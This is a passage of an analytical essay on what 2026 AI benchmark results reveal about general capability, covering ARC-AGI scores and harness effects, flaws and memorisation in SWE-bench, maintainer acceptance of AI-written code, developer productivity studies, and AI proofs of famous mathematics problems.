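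The network also trained on the worked examples in the test puzzles, though not on their hidden answers. The rules allow this technique, called test-time training, because every solver gets the examples. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. So more than half of its original score depended on what it had learned from other puzzles, although Chollet designed the puzzles so that such learning would not help much.

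N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* describes another small network. It solved 9% of the same puzzles on its own, but 47.75% with test-time training and answers chosen from 128 attempts at altered copies of each puzzle.

A program can solve some ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the second version's public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. That is more than four times o3's score on that version, although o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles.

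These systems are narrow in the way Deep Blue was. The 67-cent network can fill a green loop with yellow, but it can't explain what "inside" means, because it can't take in a question or produce anything except a coloured grid. Yet it scored 44%, while GPT-4o, which could discuss almost any subject, scored 5%. Scores up to about 50% on the first version are therefore very weak evidence of what else a system can do.

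But 44% is well below 85%, and the same network scored only 7% on the second version. Methods that use little compute seem to work less well on harder puzzles, or at least they did for a while. By December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard.

A defender of Chollet could also point out that the small network does rather well by the formula, since it had so little experience to learn from, while a language model has read trillions of words. But the formula averages over a range of tasks, and the network learns one kind of puzzle efficiently and cannot learn anything else. The 67-cent network's developer argues that language models are also learning to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general, because a general reasoner that did well on the first version would have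 done well on the second straight away. That seems too strong to me, since people also find the second version harder and take ten times as long over it, but a fall to 3% is difficult to explain without some test-specific skill.

### The 2026 prize

The ARC Prize competition is a stricter test of efficiency than the public results for commercial models. Entrants submit their systems to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs them on limited hardware without internet access. In 2025 the best entry scored 24% on the second version of ARC-AGI. It used a fairly small language model, a large supply of artificial puzzles and test-time training.

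A year later, four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Foundation announced the results on 4 December, with Yi-Chia Chen in first place at 91.25%. The winning entries are open source. More than 8,000 teams entered the year's two contests, one for the second version of ARC-AGI and one for the third.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several AI agents work on a puzzle separately. Each writes a small program to turn the input grids into the output grids and tests it on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answer. All the agents run on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto four modest graphics cards, Frieder removed parts of the network and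 stored the rest at very low precision. Frieder also trained the model further by trial and error for one of the entries.

This system is much less narrow than the 67-cent network. Its model can write programs for many purposes, and the system uses that ability to solve the puzzles. But removing parts of the model to suit one contest probably weakened some of its other abilities, and the rest of the system exists only to solve ARC puzzles. A forecaster who saw only the score, 87.22%, could not tell that it came from a cut-down model in a purpose-built system, or that o3 had reached almost the same score on an easier version with vastly more computing.

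### Games without instructions

The Foundation designed the third version to be harder to practise for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, labelled only "tu93", the player has to discover by trial and error that the goal is to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

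Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar conventions such as green for "go". They checked that games were different from each other by testing whether one short program could solve two of them. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

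A system's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as whether it completes the levels. The Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but every move in the game does, so a system that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins.

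The Foundation says that "humans can solve 100% of the environments", but this does not mean a typical person would score 100%, because people lose marks if they give up on a game or need more moves than the median. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at the test's launch. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, reached 7.8%. It had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test and 92.5% on the second, and had settled a long-standing problem in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% "scandalous". The model seemed to be a clear example of one that passes exams but fails at games a child could learn.

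### Two settings

OpenAI's staff were puzzled too, because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a much longer game. They looked at its attempts and found that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that passed the game to the model and sent its moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early discoveries about how the game worked.

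OpenAI changed both things. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and carries on from the summary. Both are normal in OpenAI's own products. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. (The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, which the Foundation keeps unpublished.)

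Other groups got much more out of the same model on the same public games by building more elaborate harnesses.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports the third result and notes that the testing budgets differed. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the last in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan its moves inside the program before making them. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and counted the better score.

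The lower half of the table is harder to interpret than the upper half. Models keep their reasoning in ordinary use, so the rise to 38.3% when they keep it on the test is ability that the standard harness had suppressed. A harness like Schema also supplies a strategy, which people devised and could test on the public games. The model still has to discover the rules and write the program, which is most of the difficulty, but some of the 95.4% may reflect test-specific skill in the harness rather than in the model.

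NVIDIA (2026) offers some evidence against this worry. Another of its agent systems, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up programs for its own chips and then connected it to the games by changing only the tools and the scoring, so the harness is hardly specific to puzzles.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Foundation tested it on the unpublished games in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000 of computing. With what the Foundation calls a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

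The adapter affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning-effort setting did. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly objected that the two scores come from different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, because the better model and the better harness each made a large difference. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning kept and compaction on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored close to 100% on the unpublished ones.

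With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was beating the more successful players. The Foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win, but says this was wrong for the leading models, which usually play a game about as efficiently as a person or better once they understand it.

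The replays partly show how Astra did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For the maze, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the Foundation credits that test's result to the model and its software together.

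Later models show the same gap between harnesses. Faisal gives these figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, so which model is best depends on the software around it.

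The Foundation defends its standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The harness lets a model keep notes, and choosing what to write down is a skill. A forecaster predicting how a model will perform in use should probably give more weight to results with the adapter, which is closer to how people run these models. A large gap between the two sets of results still means that the model depends on a particular kind of memory.

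Without both results, it can be impossible to tell whether a model is narrow or the harness is lowering its score. In the Foundation's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and 83.9% and 81.7% on the second. On the third, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Inkling may have learned to solve grid puzzles and little else of the kind, or the harness may have lowered its score. The list mixes harnesses, and at low reasoning effort Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when the Foundation switched to the adapter. Running Inkling with its reasoning kept between moves would show which explanation is right.

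### What a full score means to the Foundation

Chollet has been cautious about high scores since the first one. In 2024, he wrote about o3 that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI" (quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The series is based on the idea that an AGI would be able to solve the puzzles, so failing them is evidence that a system is not an AGI, but passing them does not prove that it is one. The results from July 2026 weaken the evidence from failure too, since a system can fail because of its harness.

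The Foundation took the same position on Astra. It called the result a major milestone and a sudden jump in what the leading models can do, and said Astra had met the third version's standard of working out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reaching a goal without instructions. But it declined to call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games cover a small part of that. They are short, their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. A new employee also has to work out what to do without full instructions, but the people around them change their minds, and nothing signals when the work is complete.

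Astra's pass was still broader than o3's. When o3 reached 87.5% on the first version, it could do almost nothing on the second. Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, 98.5% on the first and 95.0% on the second, leaving no obvious weak spot within this family of tests. The Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require a new idea rather than the use of known ones. Early scores will probably be low again, partly because the Foundation seeks out problems that current models cannot solve.

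## Coding tests and code that maintainers accept

Solved ARC puzzles have little practical use, so it is hard to check whether a high score on ARC-AGI reflects useful ability. Programming benchmarks are easier to check because their tasks come from real software projects. Researchers can ask the projects' maintainers whether they would accept a model's work, and can measure whether developers who use the models finish more software.

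### How SWE-bench Verified works

Much of the world's shared software is on GitHub, a website where anyone can read a project's code and propose changes. Someone who finds a bug describes it in a report called an issue. Someone else writes a fix and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, review the request and either ask for changes or merge the fix into the project.

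SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of 2,294 issues that people have already fixed in 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. The change then has to pass every automated test in two sets that the model never sees. The tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Those in the second set passed both before and after, so they show whether the model has broken anything else.

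Some of the original tests rejected good fixes, and some of the issues were too vague to solve. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting scores on it when they released new models.

In early 2025 the best models solved 40–52% of the problems, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and a PR is a pull request.) By February 2026 the record was 80.9%. In June, Digital Applied (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, citing a leaderboard where developers had reported 99 of the 100 scores themselves.

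### Flawed problems and remembered fixes

Progress had seemed to stall before the record reached 95%. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were at fault. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

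The most common flaw, in 35.5% of these problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue never mentioned. For example, one human fix had dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the issue described only one.

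These flaws make scores too low, but OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce fixes or details of the problems from memory. Gemini 3 Flash could produce a fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID.

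The flawed problems also roughly limit how high a model can score honestly. If 59.4% of the 138 problems are flawed, that is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%. To reach 95.0% on all 500, Claude Fable 5 must have solved at least 57 of the 82. Its score would be the same whether it used the project's conventions to work out what the tests required, which would be a real skill, or remembered the answers.

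OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, some from private code. The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith contrast early scores of about 23% on Pro with scores above 70% on Verified, and conclude that models cannot cope with novel situations. They concede that Pro's tasks are harder. A bigger problem for their argument is that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

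OpenAI also audited Pro. It counted 200 broken tasks using an automated review in which a researcher made the final judgement, and a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, as on Verified, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

### What maintainers turn down

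Even a flawless set of tests only shows whether code works. In *Research Update* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji made up of several characters. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, excluding those in which it found the human solution on GitHub. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

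| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed had about as many problems with tests, documentation and formatting as the changes that failed. So a pass was good evidence that the code worked, but little evidence that the rest of the job was done well. The sample is very small, though. A model whose changes were ready to merge 18% of the time would still produce none in 15 attempts about one time in twenty. The two projects also have high standards, and the reviewers worked for METR rather than for the projects.

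METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

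The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers graded the changes.

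Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or passed the tests without fixing the bug. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as on the automated tests, so minor flaws don't explain all the rejections.

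METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Both studies used models that are now old. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, directly tests whether a maintainer would merge a change. Its makers work at Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, a maintainer lists the faults that would rule out a merge. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes get marks for qualities like readability.

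In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The screen output is the same, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there. A maintainer who expects to look after the code for years would notice this problem, which a test that runs the program would not detect.

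Newer models may do much better. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), writing for the web-programming project Ruby on Rails, report that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at real Rails tasks in September 2026, usually in about five minutes, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The tasks differ from FrontierCode's, so the two results do not show how much models improved over the summer.

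### Developers who work with AI

These tests give a model one attempt and no help, but a developer usually explains the task, reads the result and asks for corrections. Trials with developers measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports one of these trials, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. METR also recorded the developers' screen activity in detail, with separate labels for waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions and cleaning up its code.

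The 18 tasks in METR's 2025 grading study came from projects in this trial. The researchers estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes to fix a change that passed the tests, about a third of the time needed to write it from scratch. The developer also has to explain the task, wait, and find out what is wrong, and most of the changes did not pass, so even a capable model could slow people down.

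According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) and the update it links to, newer models speed developers up instead of slowing them down, but METR no longer considers its trial method reliable enough to measure by how much.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through much of the same period. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026.

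The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces. The developers worked only about one extra day a month. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. These checks would not catch a fault that nobody notices for a year, or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

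He and colleagues cannot say exactly how much of the doubling came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and found an increase of about 12% at the start, growing to about 46% with use. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in everyone's output at the same time in early 2026, which may or may not be due to AI. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, also rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 a month per developer.

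Much of the extra work went to the reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Something similar may be happening in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines such projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did, though weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among contributors the paper classes as operators of fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024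 to below 30%.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure AI's effect on output, from single lines of code to releases, the numbered versions that people install. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

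| Measure of output | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases. The researchers explain this with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. With equal weights, a stage of this kind has the formula

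output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

where code and human work both start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by only 21%. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by 26% and no further. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with an elasticity this low there is always a limit of this kind, and a product goes through several such stages.

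Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software because some contain many more improvements than others. If a project releases a new version every month, AI could double the improvements in each version without changing the number of releases. The true increase in finished software may therefore be more than 30%. The researchers also looked at four app stores, where new products are easier to count. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four stores.

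### Ability, review or demand

So much extra code might lead to so little extra use for at least three reasons. The models may still lack some of the abilities the job requires. They may have those abilities but lack information about the project, or people with time to check their work. Or there may be little demand for more software. Only a lack of ability counts directly against the claim that these models are generally capable.

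If ability is the problem, better models should shrink the gap, and several of the early shortfalls did shrink quickly.

| Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 8 months |
| 40–52% on SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | 95.0%, June 2026 | Under a year and a half |
| Developers 19% slower with AI, early 2025 | Faster with newer models, February 2026 | About a year |

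The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has lasted longer. Newer models did better in METR's study. Many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes failed the tests, while more of Claude Opus 4's passed and fell short only on quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved. A contributor to the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* complains that the study stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a big improvement. That is a fair objection to using METR's figures for today's models. But Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than either, still lost almost half of the marks on FrontierCode, nine months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The comparison is rough because FrontierCode's tasks are harder than most on SWE-bench Verified.

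Missing information is a poor explanation for these results. In METR's 2025 study, all discussion of the projects was public, and the researchers checked that every task could be solved without private knowledge. The FrontierCode tasks come with the project's guidelines on testing and style. A model that still writes code the maintainers would reject has failed to infer their requirements from material that a human contributor could use.

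The lack of feedback may explain more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study, and these were as likely to be merged as the others. METR, by contrast, found that maintainers would reject half. The company's developers could correct a model's work before submitting it, although its reviewers had also become less strict. A direct test would let a model revise its code in response to maintainers' comments and compare how many rounds it and a person need.

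There is better evidence that human time is the limit in the stages after the code is written. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. Worse code should have needed more corrections, so the extra time seems more likely to have been spent waiting. Demirer and colleagues also found that the increases in output got smaller from stage to stage with every kind of tool they studied. Even simple autocomplete, which left developers in charge of every change, raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

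Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in the company's newer code and by 12% in code from before 2022, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The gap could reflect a lack of information, since older code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, or a lack of ability, since it also used older technology that the models may handle less well. He and colleagues could not separate the two. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can get through later stages of work too, as long as they do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

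Weak demand can't explain why a maintainer rejects a fix for a bug that users have reported. It could explain why a growing share of new apps in the app stores have almost no users, since people have limited time for new apps. But Demirer and colleagues point out that the new apps may also be worse, or that people may need longer to find them, and they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The study doesn't cover sales of business software, which would be a useful check because a company that pays for a program has usually decided that it needs one.

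The time humans spend reviewing code also depends partly on what models can do. Reviewing code is skilled cognitive work, so a generally capable model should be able to do it. If companies could trust models to review as well as their best engineers, the review queue would disappear. The company in He and colleagues' study has already moved most of the way to automated review without having to undo a larger share of its changes. It will be clearer whether the models review well enough once the company's developers have worked with the code for a few years.

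## Famous open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid two faults of the coding benchmarks. Nobody knows the answers, so no model can have memorised them, and a computer can check every step of a proof, whereas the coding benchmarks run only a few test cases. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous of these problems. Most of the systems were general language models rather than single-purpose machines like Deep Blue, but they may still be far better at mathematics than at most other work.

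### What an Olympiad medal was supposed to show

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. The problems are new each year and standard methods rarely solve them, so researchers thought a machine would need something like mathematical creativity to do well. In 2019 a group of them set winning a gold medal as a "grand challenge" for AI.

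In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, used the Olympiad to test a wider disagreement. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily and gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely and said at least 16%. An early medal would be some evidence about how abruptly powerful AI might arrive. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%.

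Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. Those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had used tools built only for mathematics, which solved four problems and took up to three days on some of them.

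A student who wins Olympiad gold at eighteen has a good chance of becoming a research mathematician. It was less clear what the medal meant for a model, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). When Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could then solve, he gave Olympiad gold as a good baseline, with a few open problems beyond it. For about ten months, then, the first systems to win gold fell well short of research mathematicians, even within mathematics.

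### The results of 2026

| Month | Problem | Outcome | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | An OpenAI language model |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solved | A team of OpenAI agents |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | Proved | An internal OpenAI model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Claude, with a mathematician guiding it |
| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved | An unnamed internal OpenAI model |

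The unit distance problem dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better, and conjectured that none does much better: for any positive ε, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved this false, so for some ε there are arrangements with arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

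By the start of August, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the general model that later got a nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, had solved ten more problems. Willison (2026) says the computing cost less than $2,000 per problem, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that the agents needed 88 hours, though they could draw on earlier human research.

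The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of such links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

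OpenAI released its proof on 6 October, along with results on 371 other problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read it that night. The proof relies on a new code with a recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness" in messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

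A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, though some don't keep their forecasts up to date. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of the sphere can be matched with it continuously, point by point. The smooth Poincaré conjecture says that at least one such match is always smooth, without corners or creases, in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth even though its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so no finite slope there.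 To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously and show that no match is smooth in both directions.

### How much people helped

People did very different amounts of the work in these cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article reporting that most of the October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work with an expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes finding the general direction, which was to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge then steered the work to a similar situation for the real problem, and says that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

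Claude had failed to solve the same problem in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version to make a serious attempt, which raised the share of the zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It is hard to say how much of the later success was due to Alpöge, because Anthropic's models had probably improved by November and Alpöge's own timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

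The Poincaré papers also draw on work by people who never prompted the model. One of their two proofs follows a programme that Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had developed years before. Morrison expressed delight in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). The model did not have to invent the whole approach, but this does not make its part unimpressive, since human mathematicians also build on each other's programmes.

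The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues on an agent built for mathematics, in which a language model proposes proof strategies and a proof checker verifies each step. The agent solved nine of Erdős's open problems. Even so, its language model is a general one, and the most famous problems were solved mainly by models that companies also develop for other work. If all of the year's results had come from systems like this agent, they would resemble Deep Blue's win much more closely.

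### How broad the results are

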